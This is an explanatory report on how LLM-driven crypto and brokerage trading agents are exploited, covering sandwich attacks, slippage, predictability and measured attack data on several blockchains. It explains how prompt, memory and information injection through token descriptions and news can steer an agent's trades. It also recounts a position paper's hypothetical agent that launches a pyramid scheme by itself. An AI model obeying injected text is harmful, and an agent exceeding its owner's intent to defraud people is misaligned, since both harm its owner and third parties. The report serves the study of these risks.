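# How AI Trading Agents Are Exploited by Other Automated Traders

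## How trading agents work on a blockchain

An LLM trading agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to choose trades. Ordinary software fetches prices and news, passes them to the model, and carries out the trades using its authority to spend money. Many of these agents trade on blockchains, which are public ledgers that a network of computers maintains jointly. Since May 2026, some have also traded shares through a retail broker.

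These agents share their markets with other automated traders, some of which profit from how other traders behave. Conventional trading bots have faced the same opponents for years, but an agent built on a language model has an additional weakness, because text that strangers write can influence what it buys. The easiest way to see where an agent can lose money is to follow one purchase from beginning to end.

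### The path of a purchase

Suppose a user puts 1,000 USDC into a wallet and asks an agent to look for promising new tokens. USDC is a stablecoin, a token whose issuer redeems it for one US dollar. A wallet is an account on the blockchain, and anyone who has its private key, a long secret number, can spend the funds in it.

*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) describes how trading agents work in ElizaOS, a widely used open-source framework for building them. Components called Providers first insert wallet balances, price feeds and the conversation so far into the model's prompt. The model then selects from a list of Actions, such as swapping one token for another. After that, components called Evaluators update the agent's stored memory. For a new token, the prompt may also contain news, social media posts and the token's metadata, meaning the name, symbol, description and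 links written by its creator. Anyone can create a token on an open blockchain and write its metadata.

The model outputs its choice as text, such as "swap 1,000 USDC for this token". Software turns this text into a transaction, a message that names the contract to use and the amounts involved, and signs it with the private key. The model need not see the key. Coinbase, a large American crypto exchange, keeps the keys of its agent wallets separate from the model's prompts and lets users cap spending per session and per transaction, according to The Paypers' *Coinbase launches Agentic Wallets for autonomous AI agents*. Such caps are part of what this report calls the policy layer, meaning fixed checks outside the model that can refuse a trade or transfer it proposes. Keeping the key out of the prompt prevents the model from leaking it, but does not prevent a bad trade that the model requests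 within its limits.

The transaction is addressed to a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain that can hold funds and that runs as written whenever someone calls it. Before a contract can take USDC out of a wallet, the wallet's owner must grant a token approval, a standing permission for the contract to move the wallet's tokens up to a set amount. The permission remains after the trade unless the owner revokes it or the contract uses it up. Trading software often requests a very large amount to avoid asking again, so a careless approval can cost the owner more than the purchase it was granted for.

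In this example the seller is a liquidity pool, a smart contract that holds two tokens and sets their exchange rate by formula from the amounts it holds. The classic formula is the constant product. If the pool holds x of one token and y of the other, each trade must leave the product unchanged:

x × y = k

If a pool holds 100,000 USDC and 1,000,000 of the new token, the quoted price is x/y, or $0.10. When the agent pays in 1,000 USDC, the pool holds 101,000 USDC, and the formula sets its new token balance at about 990,099. The agent receives the other 9,901 or so tokens at an average price of $0.101. This is 1% more than the quoted price because the order equalled 1% of the pool's USDC. With a 10,000 USDC order, the agent would have paid 10% more than the quoted price. Large orders in small pools are therefore expensive even when no other trader interferes. Pools also charge a small fee,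 which this example leaves out.

The agent's software can calculate this effect in advance only for the pool's current state, and other trades may move the price first. The software therefore sets a slippage tolerance, which is how much the price can worsen before the trade is cancelled. With a tolerance of 2%, the transaction would specify a minimum of about 9,700 tokens, and the contract would reject the swap if the pool could no longer supply that many. A tight tolerance causes many cancelled trades in a fast market, each of which may still cost a network fee, while a loose one lets any observer see how much worse a price the agent will accept.

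Observers can see a signed transaction because it does not take effect at once. On Ethereum, the main blockchain for smart contracts, it normally enters a public queue, where anyone can read the token, the amount and the minimum. Specialised operators called block builders choose transactions from the queue and arrange them into a block, the batch that the network adds to the ledger. The profit from choosing which transactions enter a block and in what order is called maximal extractable value (MEV), and traders who want a particular position pay builders for it. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, concludes that agents should treat the public queue as hostile. Agents can instead use private order flow, meaning transactions sent directly to block builders. This hides the order from the public, but not from the builder who receives it. Other blockchains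 organise their queues differently, and some do not publish them, so exposure varies with the network.

Once the block is final, the trade is final too, and no bank can reverse the payment. Algithami contrasts this with an ordinary web service, where a mistaken request usually returns wrong information and the program can try again, while a mistaken blockchain transaction can cause a permanent loss. An agent that works overnight may complete many trades before its owner checks on it.

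### What a language model changes

*SoK* (Mao, Wang et al., 2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, distinguishes autonomous financial agents from three older kinds of software. Programmatic traders follow fixed rules, advisory agents cannot execute anything, and co-pilot systems need a person to confirm each trade. An autonomous agent controls assets or payment credentials and plans and executes transactions without approval for each one. In practice autonomy varies, and *SoK* describes a scale from pure advice, through supervised trading within strict limits and delegated trading with periodic review, to full autonomy under broad goals.

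Unlike a programmatic trader, an LLM agent reads free text. A conventional bot might buy whenever a token's price on one exchange falls a set amount below its price on another. A persuasive token description has no effect on this bot because its code doesn't read descriptions. An LLM agent can use the description, which is much of its appeal to people who trade new tokens on news and rumour, but the description can also mislead it.

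An AI agent's choices are also less fixed, because a model's output can vary between runs even when the input is identical, as Algithami notes. *When AI Agents Meet MEV* (Ye, Xu and Wu, 2026) instead assumes that agents follow nearly deterministic policies, so an attacker can learn an agent's habits from its past transactions. These descriptions can both be true of the same system. The model's choice of token may be hard to predict, while the software that executes the choice always checks the market at the same interval, spends the same amount and sets the same tolerance.

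The more serious difference is that a language model has no enforced separation between instructions and data. Conventional software keeps the two apart, so it does not run a token's name as a command unless a programmer has made an error. A language model receives the owner's orders, the price table, the token description and the news story as one sequence of text. Developers can label the parts and train the model to give outside text less authority, but this produces only a learned tendency, which some wording may overcome. They also cannot make the model ignore outside text, because the agent needs to use token descriptions in its decisions.

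Three kinds of attack follow from this:

- Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that the agent obeys as an instruction; it is indirect when an attacker plants it in material the agent fetches.
- Memory injection is the planting of false entries in an agent's stored memory so that they steer later decisions.
- Information injection is feeding an agent false evidence, such as invented news, without giving it any instruction.

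Information injection is hard to defend against because it would work even on a model that perfectly separated data from instructions. An agent that buys on good news is working as designed when it acts on a false report it can't check.

### Four routes to loss, and ordinary bad trading

Other parties can exploit each stage of the purchase. In a sandwich attack, a program buys just before a victim's purchase and sells just after it, so that the victim pays a higher price. The attacker must know or guess the order before it executes, and the victim's slippage tolerance limits how much the attacker can take. Bait contracts are tokens, pools or other contracts built to look profitable to an automated trader and take its money. One example is a token that a buyer cannot resell.

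Hostile text in token data and web pages affects an agent while it is still gathering information. An attacker can publish the text once and wait for any agent to read it. Injected instructions and false news reach an agent through a channel it relies on, such as its conversations, memory or news feed. These two routes overlap because a command hidden in a token description is also an indirect prompt injection.

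Predation here means profit that one automated actor makes by exploiting how another automated actor behaves, at that actor's expense. A useful test is whether the agent would have kept more of its money had the other program done nothing. Many losses are not predation. If an agent buys a token and the price falls because interest fades, the agent has made a bad trade, even though somebody sold it the token. The extra 1% in the example above is the normal cost of using a small pool. An arbitrage bot, a program that profits from price differences between markets, might then sell the token in this pool because the agent's purchase raised the price. The bot profits from the agent's trade, but the agent would have paid the same without it. A sandwich attack is predation, because the victim would have paid less without the attacker's earlier purchase.

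The definition also requires a program on both sides, which is often hard to establish. Yu and colleagues note that a blockchain records what a wallet did but not whether software or a person initiated it. A person may have stolen from an agent by writing one deceptive message by hand. That is still a loss through one of the four routes, but it is weaker evidence that automated traders exploit agents.

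### How widely agents trade and pay in 2026

Giving an agent money has become easy. Coinbase announced its Agentic Wallets on 11 February 2026, saying that existing agents "can recommend a trade, but they can't execute it" (PYMNTS, *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents*). A user installs the wallet with one command and then types orders such as "Buy $5 of ETH" (*Wallet setup*, a guide from Base, the blockchain that Coinbase started). In June, Coinbase added a service that lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money (Riley, 2026, *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money*).

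The number of agents that use such wallets is much harder to establish. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted 386,665 agent identities in a public blockchain registry in August 2026. Registered agents are not necessarily active. One network held 62% of the identities but only 2% of the feedback records that users leave about agents. The study also sampled 605 wallets linked to registered agents that offer tools to other software, of which 445 had sent at least one successful transaction since January. Trades on decentralised exchanges made up 15% of these wallets' 87,359 transactions, and token approvals another 9%. The share of trades could be higher, because the researchers could not classify 52% of the transactions. The sample was also not specific to trading agents. Marketing is a poor guide too, because many advertised agents do not trade autonomously.

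The largest headline numbers are for payments, and most concern x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a web resource, typically a fraction of a cent to a few cents for data or computing. The seller's server answers a request with a price, the buyer's software signs a payment, and an intermediary called a facilitator submits it to the blockchain and covers the network fee. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports a count by the analytics firm Chainalysis of more than 138 million agent payments on Base.

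*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou et al., 2026) found little independent demand behind a total of nearly the same size. The study traced 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million, made on Base between September 2025 and June 2026. In 21% of them, the payer and recipient were the same wallet or the money circulated in a closed loop. Another 64% stayed within clusters of wallets that showed signs of a common origin, such as a shared source of funds. Facilitators cover the fees, so anyone can generate such payments almost for free, and the study estimates that reproducing the whole count would cost about $356,000 in fees. It puts the value of independent payments between $188,000, the amount shown to have reached a known service, and $20.3 million, the amount it could not show to be manufactured.

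Even a genuine payment may not come from an agent, because a simple script leaves the same record. Hodge (2026) examined $52.7 million in x402 payments made on three blockchains since May 2025 in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain intelligence firm TRM Labs. Removing self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with fewer than ten buyers left $25.6 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, appeared to come from agents. Hodge acknowledges that the tests may miss single-purpose agents, because they classify a wallet that always pays the same price as a script. Still, missed agents could not explain the whole gap between these sums and the headline counts. x402 is also used mostly to pay for services, so even a correct figure would reveal little about how much agents trade.

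The figures for brokerage accounts are firmer. On 27 May 2026, the American retail broker Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents of their choice through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools (Robinhood, 2026). The Next Web's *Robinhood is letting AI agents trade stocks and spend money* called it the first major retail brokerage to open both trading and spending to AI agents. Robinhood (2026) reported that by 29 September, over 150,000 customers had opened agentic trading accounts and agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. Those uses can be price lookups as well as orders, so the figure is not a count of trades.

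Robinhood's newer in-app agents can spend only what the customer puts in a separate account, and customers must approve each trade unless they switch that setting off. With approval on, the product is closer to a co-pilot than to an autonomous agent. Brokerage orders also do not pass through a blockchain's public waiting area, which removes the opening that sandwich attacks most often use. But the agents are still exposed to text. One of the data services Robinhood announced for them tracks emerging narratives in social media chatter about thousands of US stocks.

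## Why a visible and predictable trader loses money: the theory

To carry out a sandwich attack, an attacker must know about a purchase in advance and be able to place trades before and after it in the same block. The pool's pricing formula then determines the victim's loss, so an example with round numbers shows most of how the attack works.

### One sandwich, from the victim's side

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ETH, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and 2,000,000 USDC. The quoted price is 2,000 USDC per ETH. Ignoring fees for now, every trade must keep the product of the two amounts at 2 billion. If an agent spends 20,000 USDC and nobody interferes, the pool ends up with 2,020,000 USDC and 990.099 ETH, and the agent receives the other 9.901 ETH.

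Now suppose another program sees the order coming and spends 10,000 USDC first:

| Step | USDC in pool | ETH in pool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2,000,000 | 1,000.000 | |
| Attacker spends 10,000 USDC | 2,010,000 | 995.025 | Attacker gets 4.975 ETH |
| Agent spends 20,000 USDC | 2,030,000 | 985.222 | Agent gets 9.803 ETH |
| Attacker sells 4.975 ETH | 2,019,801 | 990.197 | Attacker gets 10,199 USDC |

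The agent paid the same amount but received 0.098 ETH less, a loss of about 1%, or roughly 200 USDC. The attacker gained about 200 USDC. The attacker did not need to predict whether ETH would rise, because the agent's own purchase raised the price.

Slippage tolerance caps this loss. With a tolerance of 1%, the agent's transaction requires at least 9.802 ETH, so the trade in the table only just goes through. A noticeably larger first purchase would have cancelled the trade the attacker wanted to exploit. With a tolerance of 5%, the agent could lose up to 0.495 ETH, or about 1,000 USDC. With 0.5%, the minimum is 9.851 ETH, and an attacker could take only about 100 USDC.

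A 0.5% tolerance would also cancel the trade if ordinary buyers pushed the price up by 0.6% while the order waited. Heimbach and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Eliminating Sandwich Attacks with the Help of Game Theory*, treated the choice of tolerance as a trade-off between being attacked and having the trade fail. They criticised the large exchanges for suggesting the same tolerance for every trade, and proposed an algorithm that sets it based on the size of the order and the state of the pool. In their tests, most publicly broadcast trades could avoid sandwich attacks with a low risk of failure, even against an attacker with unlimited funds and full control over the order of transactions.

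Fees also protect some traders. Many pools charge 0.3% of the amount paid in, and the attacker pays this twice, which would take about 60 of the 200 USDC in the example. The attacker's gain per dollar grows with the size of the victim's order, so an attack on an order below a certain size, about 6,000 USDC in this pool, cannot cover its fees. Agents that buy new tokens in small pools are therefore good targets, unlike those that make small purchases in deep pools.

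### Predicting an order that nobody can see

An agent can hide its orders by using private order flow, but this helps only if an attacker cannot infer them another way. Ye and colleagues model agents whose next trade is predictable from their earlier ones, and treat the same agent as both an attacker and a target.

As a hunter, the agent looks for a token that costs less on one blockchain than on another. It buys on the cheaper one, moves the token across a bridge (a service that transfers tokens between blockchains), and sells. The price may change during the transfer, so the agent balances expected profit against risk. Its best trade size is:

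x* = p(μ − p) / (λσ²)

Here p is the price the agent pays, μ is the price it expects on the other blockchain, σ² is the variance of that price, and λ is the agent's aversion to risk. The agent trades more when the expected gap between μ and p is wide and less when prices are volatile. The developer chooses λ, and it stays fixed until the developer changes it, whereas a human trader's λ would depend on temperament.

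This regularity makes the agent a target, because other traders can learn its schedule, trading threshold and usual trade size from its past transactions. The bridge reveals more, since anyone can see the transfer leave the first blockchain before the tokens arrive on the second. Ye and colleagues cite an average of 242 seconds for trades that use a bridge, which gives an observer about four minutes to buy or sell ahead of the agent.

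Ye and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation. An agent traded about once every ten periods, and an attacker used its last 20 trades to predict the timing and route of the next one. The attacker followed simple rules, such as assuming the usual interval and the most common route. Against a fully regular agent, it was right every time. The researchers then added noise to the agent's timing, trade size and choice of route, with protection levels ranging from 0 to 1. The attacker's success rate fell to 54.2% at level 0.4 and 16.0% at level 0.8. Routes were harder to disguise than timing. At level 0.8, the attacker still predicted the route correctly 52.5% of the time, but the timing only 31.6% of the time.

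Randomization reduces profit because the agent sometimes trades at a worse moment or in a worse amount. In the model, the loss from randomizing trade size is proportional to the variance of the noise, so doubling the typical deviation quadruples the loss, and small variations cost little. For all the randomization combined, Ye and colleagues report that levels of about 0.4 to 0.6 cut exposure by more than half with a "modest" loss of profit, but they give no figure for that loss. They recommend this range because the curves for profit and protection cross there. This is weak support, since the two curves have different units and the crossing point depends on how the axes are scaled. The accuracy figures also measure how often guesses are correct rather than how much money is lost.

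### How regular is a language model?

The simulated agent follows a schedule with adjustable noise and contains no language model, so the simulation cannot test whether LLM agents are as regular as the theory assumes. Experiments that give a model the same input several times suggest that it often chooses different trades.

*AlphaForgeBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had models decide repeatedly whether to buy, hold or sell on identical market data. The test used a temperature of zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each next word, so a setting of zero should make the output repeatable, but the models still produced different sequences of trades. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) replayed situations from a live trading platform at a temperature of 0.6. When the models had to trade and each situation was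 run three times, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of market or direction in 35% of cases. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family did so in about 90–95%.

Other tests found more consistency. In *ContractBench* (2026), a benchmark for LLM agents that fixes other sources of randomness, 86.6% of model–task pairs gave the same result in all three runs at temperature zero. But it compared results, and two runs can reach the same result by different steps. In *Business Arena* (2026), a simulated marketplace, differences between runs of the same model accounted for 35.2% of the variation in scores.

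Output that varies can still be exploitable. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested models in a version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two hidden choices match and the other wins if they differ. The only safe strategy is to choose at random with the right odds. Without a tool for generating random choices, the models nearly always made the same choice in a given version of the game, influenced by their own prize and the order of the options. An opponent needed relatively few observations to earn more than it could have against ideal play. What it learned from one agent might also help it against others that use the same model and similar prompts. The number of options may explain the contrast with the trading replays. A slight bias is enough to decide between two options, but it leaves the choice hard to predict when a model picks among dozens of markets that look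 equally good.

The software around the model also makes agents' trades more predictable. Barton and colleagues found that 46.5% of their agents' new positions were in the few markets shown on a list of top movers, compared with the 8.9% expected from random choice. The list showed the markets with the largest gains, losses and trading volumes, which anyone can calculate from public data. An attacker who cannot predict one agent may therefore be able to predict where a group will buy. Agents in live fleets have at times rushed into the same token together.

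A developer can also remove the model's variability. Zhang and colleagues recommend having the model write a trading strategy as code, which ordinary software then runs identically every time. This makes the agent easier to test but recreates the regular trader in Ye and colleagues' model. The assumption of near-determinism therefore fits schedules, spending limits and model-written code well, but is a poor fit for a model's moment-to-moment choices of token.

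If a developer wants randomness as a defence, an ordinary random number generator is a better source than the model. *Failure to Mix* (2025) found that models struggle to follow a requested probability distribution. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) found that some can recognise when random play is best, but not reliably. A prompting method tested in *String Seed of Thought* (2025) made a model harder to exploit at rock-paper-scissors, against ten strong programs that could see all earlier moves. For trade timing and size, though, a few lines of conventional code avoid the problem. Randomness is less suited to choosing the token or the direction, because an agent with a good reason to buy would lose by sometimes selling.

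### The theorem on shared investment algorithms

The same issue arises on a larger scale when many people share one strategy. *The CoinAlg Bind* (Fábrega, Austgen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "collective investment algorithm", or CoinAlg, for an algorithm that a community of users shares to decide or execute their trades. Examples include robo-advisers at conventional firms, trading software that many people copy, and crypto funds that present an AI as their manager. The paper's central claim is that a CoinAlg cannot be economically fair without losing profit to arbitrage, which here includes sandwich attacks and front-running (trading ahead of an order one knows is coming).

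The argument depends on what the public can predict. Let π be the true probability distribution of the algorithm's next trade in a given market state, and let π′ be the distribution that an outsider would infer from public information. The algorithm is ε-private if, averaged over any finite set of market states,

average distance between π′ and π ≥ ε

The distance is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. It is 0 when outsiders know the odds exactly and 1 when the two distributions have nothing in common. Publishing an algorithm's code makes it transparent, and so does letting outsiders query it freely. An algorithm that trades at random is still fully transparent by this definition if outsiders know the odds.

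The definition of fairness compares an insider, who knows everything about the algorithm's strategy except the outcome of its random choices, with an outsider, who has only public information. Each can trade before and after the algorithm's own trades, in separate copies of the market. The algorithm is fair if the outsider has a strategy for which the insider has at most a chosen probability of earning more than a chosen margin above the outsider. This definition is narrow because a fund that everybody can sandwich equally well counts as fair, although its investors lose money.

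Fábrega and colleagues prove that an unfair algorithm must be private. If an insider can earn more than any outsider, the insider must know something the public does not. A private algorithm can still be fair, because some secrets have no market value. But they show that privacy does create unfairness when the hidden information is worth money. For example, an operator who knows the fund will buy a token tomorrow can buy it today.

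Publishing the strategy removes the insider's advantage but lets anyone exploit the fund. The cost of transparency is the difference in profit between a private algorithm that nobody sandwiches and an identical public one. For a single trade this cost is zero, because the algorithm can set its price limit just above the current price. An attacker who buys first then pushes the price past the limit, which cancels the trade and leaves nothing to exploit.

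The result changes when trading is repeated, because the attacker can threaten to cancel all the fund's future trades, by pushing the price past the limit each time, unless the fund loosens its limit enough for the attacker to profit. Fábrega and colleagues simplify this to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts the split or destroys the sum. Cancelling trades costs the attacker money, so a rational attacker would accept any share, however small, and the fund could ignore the threat. The attacker must therefore commit to the punishment in advance, for example through a smart contract that carries it out automatically. Under their theorem, an attacker who has made this commitment can enforce an equilibrium in which the fund surrenders a positive share in every round.

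This result is narrower than the claim that no CoinAlg can escape. The proof assumes a deterministic algorithm, a single pool with the constant-product formula, and an attacker who can always get the position it wants in the block. It also treats all attackers as one, but separate attackers would each prefer that somebody else pay to cancel the fund's trades, which could make the threat harder to sustain. Fábrega and colleagues note that truly transparent CoinAlgs do not yet exist, so nobody has observed this bargaining in practice.

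Their simulations, which do not rely on the threat, added an imaginary fund and an attacker to historical data from two pools on Uniswap, a large decentralised exchange, covering June 2024 to July 2025. The fund had perfect foresight of prices and sent its orders privately. The attacker reduced the fund's profit in all 3,072 combinations of settings. In one illustrated case, sandwiching a transparent fund cut its profit by 27.6%. When the fund was private but leaked one bit before each trade, showing whether it planned to buy or sell, the reduction was 17.8%. An attacker who copied the fund's trades one block early captured nearly all the profit the fund would otherwise have made.

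In Fábrega and colleagues' study, random timing protected the fund less than one might expect from Ye and colleagues' figures. The fund traded at hidden random times, about twice a day on average. The attacker bought around the expected time, held until the fund traded, and still made a substantial average profit. Ye and colleagues count a wrong guess about timing as a failure, but an attacker who knows the direction of a trade can be early and still profit, at the risk that the price falls in the meantime. Private order flow did not help, because the attacker never needed to see the order.

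A fund with perfect foresight is also an unusually attractive victim because copying its trades is profitable. Copying an agent with no skill earns nothing on average, and the agents in Barton and colleagues' replays chose no better than chance. Sandwich attacks depend on the size of the victim's trades rather than its skill, and the simulated attacker left trades alone when they barely moved the price.

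Yu and colleagues cite the theorem as showing that agents with publicly visible wallets can be front-run. This holds only if an agent's trades follow a pattern that lets an attacker predict the next one from the wallet's history.

As a partial remedy, Fábrega and colleagues propose a randomizing wrapper. The private strategy produces a range of acceptable trades, and a separate published program picks one at random inside secure hardware that the operator cannot observe, so even an insider cannot know the exact trade in advance. The wrapper may sometimes pick a less profitable trade, although varying the timing reduces profit little when a strategy relies on long-term forecasts. In conventional finance, regulated managers can keep their strategies secret because investor-protection rules restrict what insiders may do with them.

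### Agents with wallets as a source of harm

These models describe how an agent loses money, but an agent can also take money from others, perhaps without its owner intending it. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, argue that agents with access to crypto can cause kinds of harm that agents with ordinary money cannot. Juels is also an author of *The CoinAlg Bind*.

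Marino and Juels start from four properties of blockchains. No bank or government can easily stop a transaction (sovereignty). Nobody can reverse a transaction or, in most cases, alter a contract once it is running (immutability). Accounts carry no names (pseudonymity). Contracts pay out automatically when their conditions are met, so the parties don't need to trust each other (trustless transactions). Marino and Juels combine these properties with the tendency of AI agents to make mistakes, pursue goals their owners did not intend, and operate at large scale.

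Their running example is an agent whose owner tells it to increase its crypto holdings however it sees fit. The agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Marino and Juels use this case to illustrate three new routes to harm:

- Autonomy: the contract may go on collecting money from victims even after somebody shuts the agent down.
- Anonymity: investigators may be unable to trace the scheme to the agent, or to tell whether software or a person created it.
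- Automaticity: the agent can hire help through contracts that guarantee payment, and the people it hires may not know that they work for software.

An attacking program therefore need not have a criminal behind it. An agent with a broad instruction to make money might turn to market manipulation or fraud by itself. Anonymity would also make such cases hard to count. This position paper argues that the danger is plausible but does not measure how often agents behave this way.

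Marino and Juels acknowledge the objections that some stablecoin issuers can freeze funds, that exchanges can identify customers who convert crypto into ordinary money, and that Ethereum has reversed transactions at least once. Critics might also say that these are familiar crypto crimes with a new perpetrator. Marino and Juels reply that the combination is new, because software can repeat a fraud at a scale no person could manage and can adopt harmful intermediate goals that nobody gave it. Their reply is more convincing about scale than about the individual crimes, most of which people already commit with the same tools.

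### What the models leave out

None of the formal models includes an agent that reads text. The attackers in these models have to predict a trade, but someone who can place a false story or a hidden instruction in an agent's input may be able to cause one. Such an attacker already knows which token the agent will buy, so randomness in the agent's choices offers little protection. Random timing would help only if the attacker needed to trade at a precise moment.

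The models also make attacking easier than it is in a real market. Heimbach and Wattenhofer assume the attacker can order transactions as it likes at no extra cost, and Fábrega and colleagues treat all attackers as one. In practice, rival attackers bid against each other for places in the block, and much of the profit can go to block builders. The victim loses the same amount whoever keeps the profit, but how it is divided affects how many attackers find the business worthwhile.

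The theory also mostly leaves out learning. Ye and colleagues' attacker applies fixed rules to an agent that never notices its losses, while a real agent might change its habits or move to another exchange after a run of bad prices. *Do Language Models Mix?* leaves open whether opponents that adapt would learn to exploit the biases it found. The theory explains how a loss arises and what limits its size, but how many agents suffer such losses depends on how many trade in small pools, with loose tolerances, through channels that others can watch or predict.

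## Sandwich attacks measured on live blockchains

Researchers began measuring bots that profit from transaction order several years before language models controlled crypto wallets. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "miner extractable value", named after the miners who then assembled Ethereum's blocks. Ethereum no longer uses miners, and the term is now "maximal extractable value". The paper found at least $6 million in revenue from one narrow kind of arbitrage, in which a bot combined several trades into one transaction and made a profit in every token involved. In an example from November 2018, someone offered to buy an obscure token at ten times the market price, probably because of a programming error, and a bot filled the order. Bots that saw the same opportunity outbid each other for an early place in the block. The $6 million does not include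 sandwich attacks, which became prominent on Ethereum around 2020.

### Recognizing a sandwich in the records

A blockchain doesn't record why someone made a trade, so researchers look for a pattern of trades that suggests a sandwich attack. In the simplest pattern, one account buys and then sells in the same pool and block, and another account buys in between.

This search can produce many false matches. Traders often reach pools through shared contracts called routers, so a method that identifies traders by contract may count two unrelated traders as one attacker. Arbitrage bots also trade so often that some of their purchases and sales fall on either side of someone else's trade by chance.

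Gogol, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *How to Serve Your Sandwich?*, searched five rollups, blockchains that process transactions separately and record the results on Ethereum. They found about 54,500 sandwich-shaped patterns from January to September 2025, nearly all on Base, and concluded that about 95% were not economically consistent with an attack. A real attacker sells roughly what it bought, but in 86% of the Base patterns the two trades differed in size by more than 10%. The suspected bots also did not specialize in sandwich attacks, since the median one on Base produced 14 of these patterns in nine months while sending more than 6,000 transactions a day.

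One of the tests Gogol and colleagues use is weaker than the others because a real attack can fail it. They expect an attacker's first purchase to be about half the size of the victim's, because their model gives that as the most profitable amount, and their profit estimates use the same formula. In a constant-product pool, however, the attacker's gain before fees keeps growing with the size of the first purchase, up to the limit set by the victim's slippage tolerance. In the previous section's example, an attacker who spent 20,000 USDC instead of 10,000 would have gained about 400 USDC instead of 200, if the victim had accepted a 2% worse price.

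A later study, *No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026), used stricter rules and reached a similar conclusion about Base. It required the suspected attacker to resell an amount within 1% of what it had bought, and on most blockchains to do so within five blocks. It then kept only bots that had made at least 100 sandwiches, at least 60% of them profitable, and whose sandwich trades made up at least a quarter of all their trades. For the nine months that Gogol and colleagues studied, these rules left a single sandwich bot on Base. All 239 of its attacks spanned several blocks, so a search within single blocks could not have found them.

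### Private orders on Ethereum

Private order flow is the usual defence against sandwich attacks, and most Ethereum trades now use it. The share of token swaps that entered the public queue fell from 60% in mid-2023 to below 20% by mid-2026, according to Heimbach and colleagues.

Mancino and Rezzoli (2025), in *Sandwiched and Silent*, examined how well sending transactions privately protected traders from sandwich attacks in November and December 2024. They treated a transaction as private if an archive of the public queue had no record of it before it entered a block. They confirmed 2,932 sandwich attacks on private transactions, compared with 117,581 on public ones. The private attacks cost victims about $409,000 and earned attackers about $294,000. The median loss was $27 and the largest was $2,745. One bot carried out nearly 65% of these attacks, and the next most active bot made only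 229.

These totals are uncertain. The largest recorded profit, $37,965, is almost 14 times the largest recorded loss and makes up 13% of all the profits. It could reflect an attack with several victims or a pricing error by the data service that supplied the valuations. The number of attacks may also be too high. Outages in the archive made public transactions look private, which would inflate the count, although Mancino and Rezzoli call their estimates lower bounds. Heimbach and colleagues found substantially fewer attacks, partly because of these outages, but they also counted only bots that specialised in private orders.

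Mancino and Rezzoli also tracked what victims did after an attack on a public order. Of 36,205 first-time victims, 37.2% began using private order flow within 60 days. The share rose to 54% among those attacked seven times, which Mancino and Rezzoli interpret as learning. But frequent victims also trade more, which gives them more chances to send a private order for any reason. Private transactions also grew from 32% of all Ethereum transactions in November 2024 to 50% in February 2025, and the study had no comparison group of traders who had not been attacked. Victims who switched had lost about as much as those who did not, so larger losses do not explain the switch.

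More than 90% of first-time victims were active again within 60 days, many of them on the same day. Mancino and Rezzoli suggest that these users either did not notice the attack or accepted it as a cost of trading. Automated traders that do not check their execution prices would produce the same pattern, because they would keep trading after an attack.

### Three years of attacks on six blockchains

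Heimbach and colleagues looked for attacks on orders that should have been protected, either because the user sent them privately or because the blockchain's design makes front-running difficult. They covered July 2023 to June 2026 and found persistent attackers on four of six blockchains. The exceptions were Arbitrum, whose design resembles Base's, and Monad, which launched only in November 2025.

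| | Ethereum (private orders) | Tron | Base | Solana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 30,607 | 38,567 | 1,889 | 28.0 million |
| Bots | 7 | 12 | 4 | 8,631 |
| Attackers' profit before fees | $622,358 | $901,069 | $3,031 | $383.4 million |
| Attackers' profit after fees | $254,566 | $642,542 | $2,416 | $345.2 million |
| Median distance from first trade to victim | 58 | 13 | 2 | 1 |
| Median distance from victim to last trade | 131 | 23 | 1 | 1 |
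| Attacks with another trade in between | 28.4% | 10.3% | 4.4% | 44.6% |

Distances are counted in transactions, so 1 means the two trades were next to each other. The study reports attackers' profits rather than victims' losses. Victims probably lost somewhat more than the attacker's profit before fees, since the attacker also pays the pool's trading fee out of its gain.

Solana, a fast blockchain popular for trading new tokens, accounts for nearly all the money, but its count depends heavily on the definition of a sandwich bot. The total is 28.0 million when sandwich trades must make up a quarter of a bot's trades, but it would fall to 18.0 million if the threshold were half and rise to 34.9 million if it were a tenth. The counts for private orders on Ethereum barely change under the same adjustments. Similarities in the code and deployment history of the seven bots there suggest that one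 operator ran them all.

The distances show how much less control attackers have over where their trades land around private orders. For public orders on Ethereum, attackers can pay for places directly around the victim, and the median distance on each side is one transaction. Attackers on private orders know less about where the victim will land when they send their trades, and many other transactions end up in between.

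Most of these don't harm the attack, because only trades in the same pool change the price. When another trade in the pool comes between the attacker's purchase and sale, it can eliminate the profit. The published shares imply that about 27% of attacks interrupted this way lost money on Ethereum, and about 41% on Tron. Even so, 91.9% of all attacks on private Ethereum orders were profitable before fees, compared with 98.9% of those on public orders.

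Private order flow protects traders mainly by making attacks rarer. Over the same three years, 195 bots made 1.79 million attacks on public Ethereum orders, about 58 times as many as specialist bots made on private orders.

### How private orders become visible

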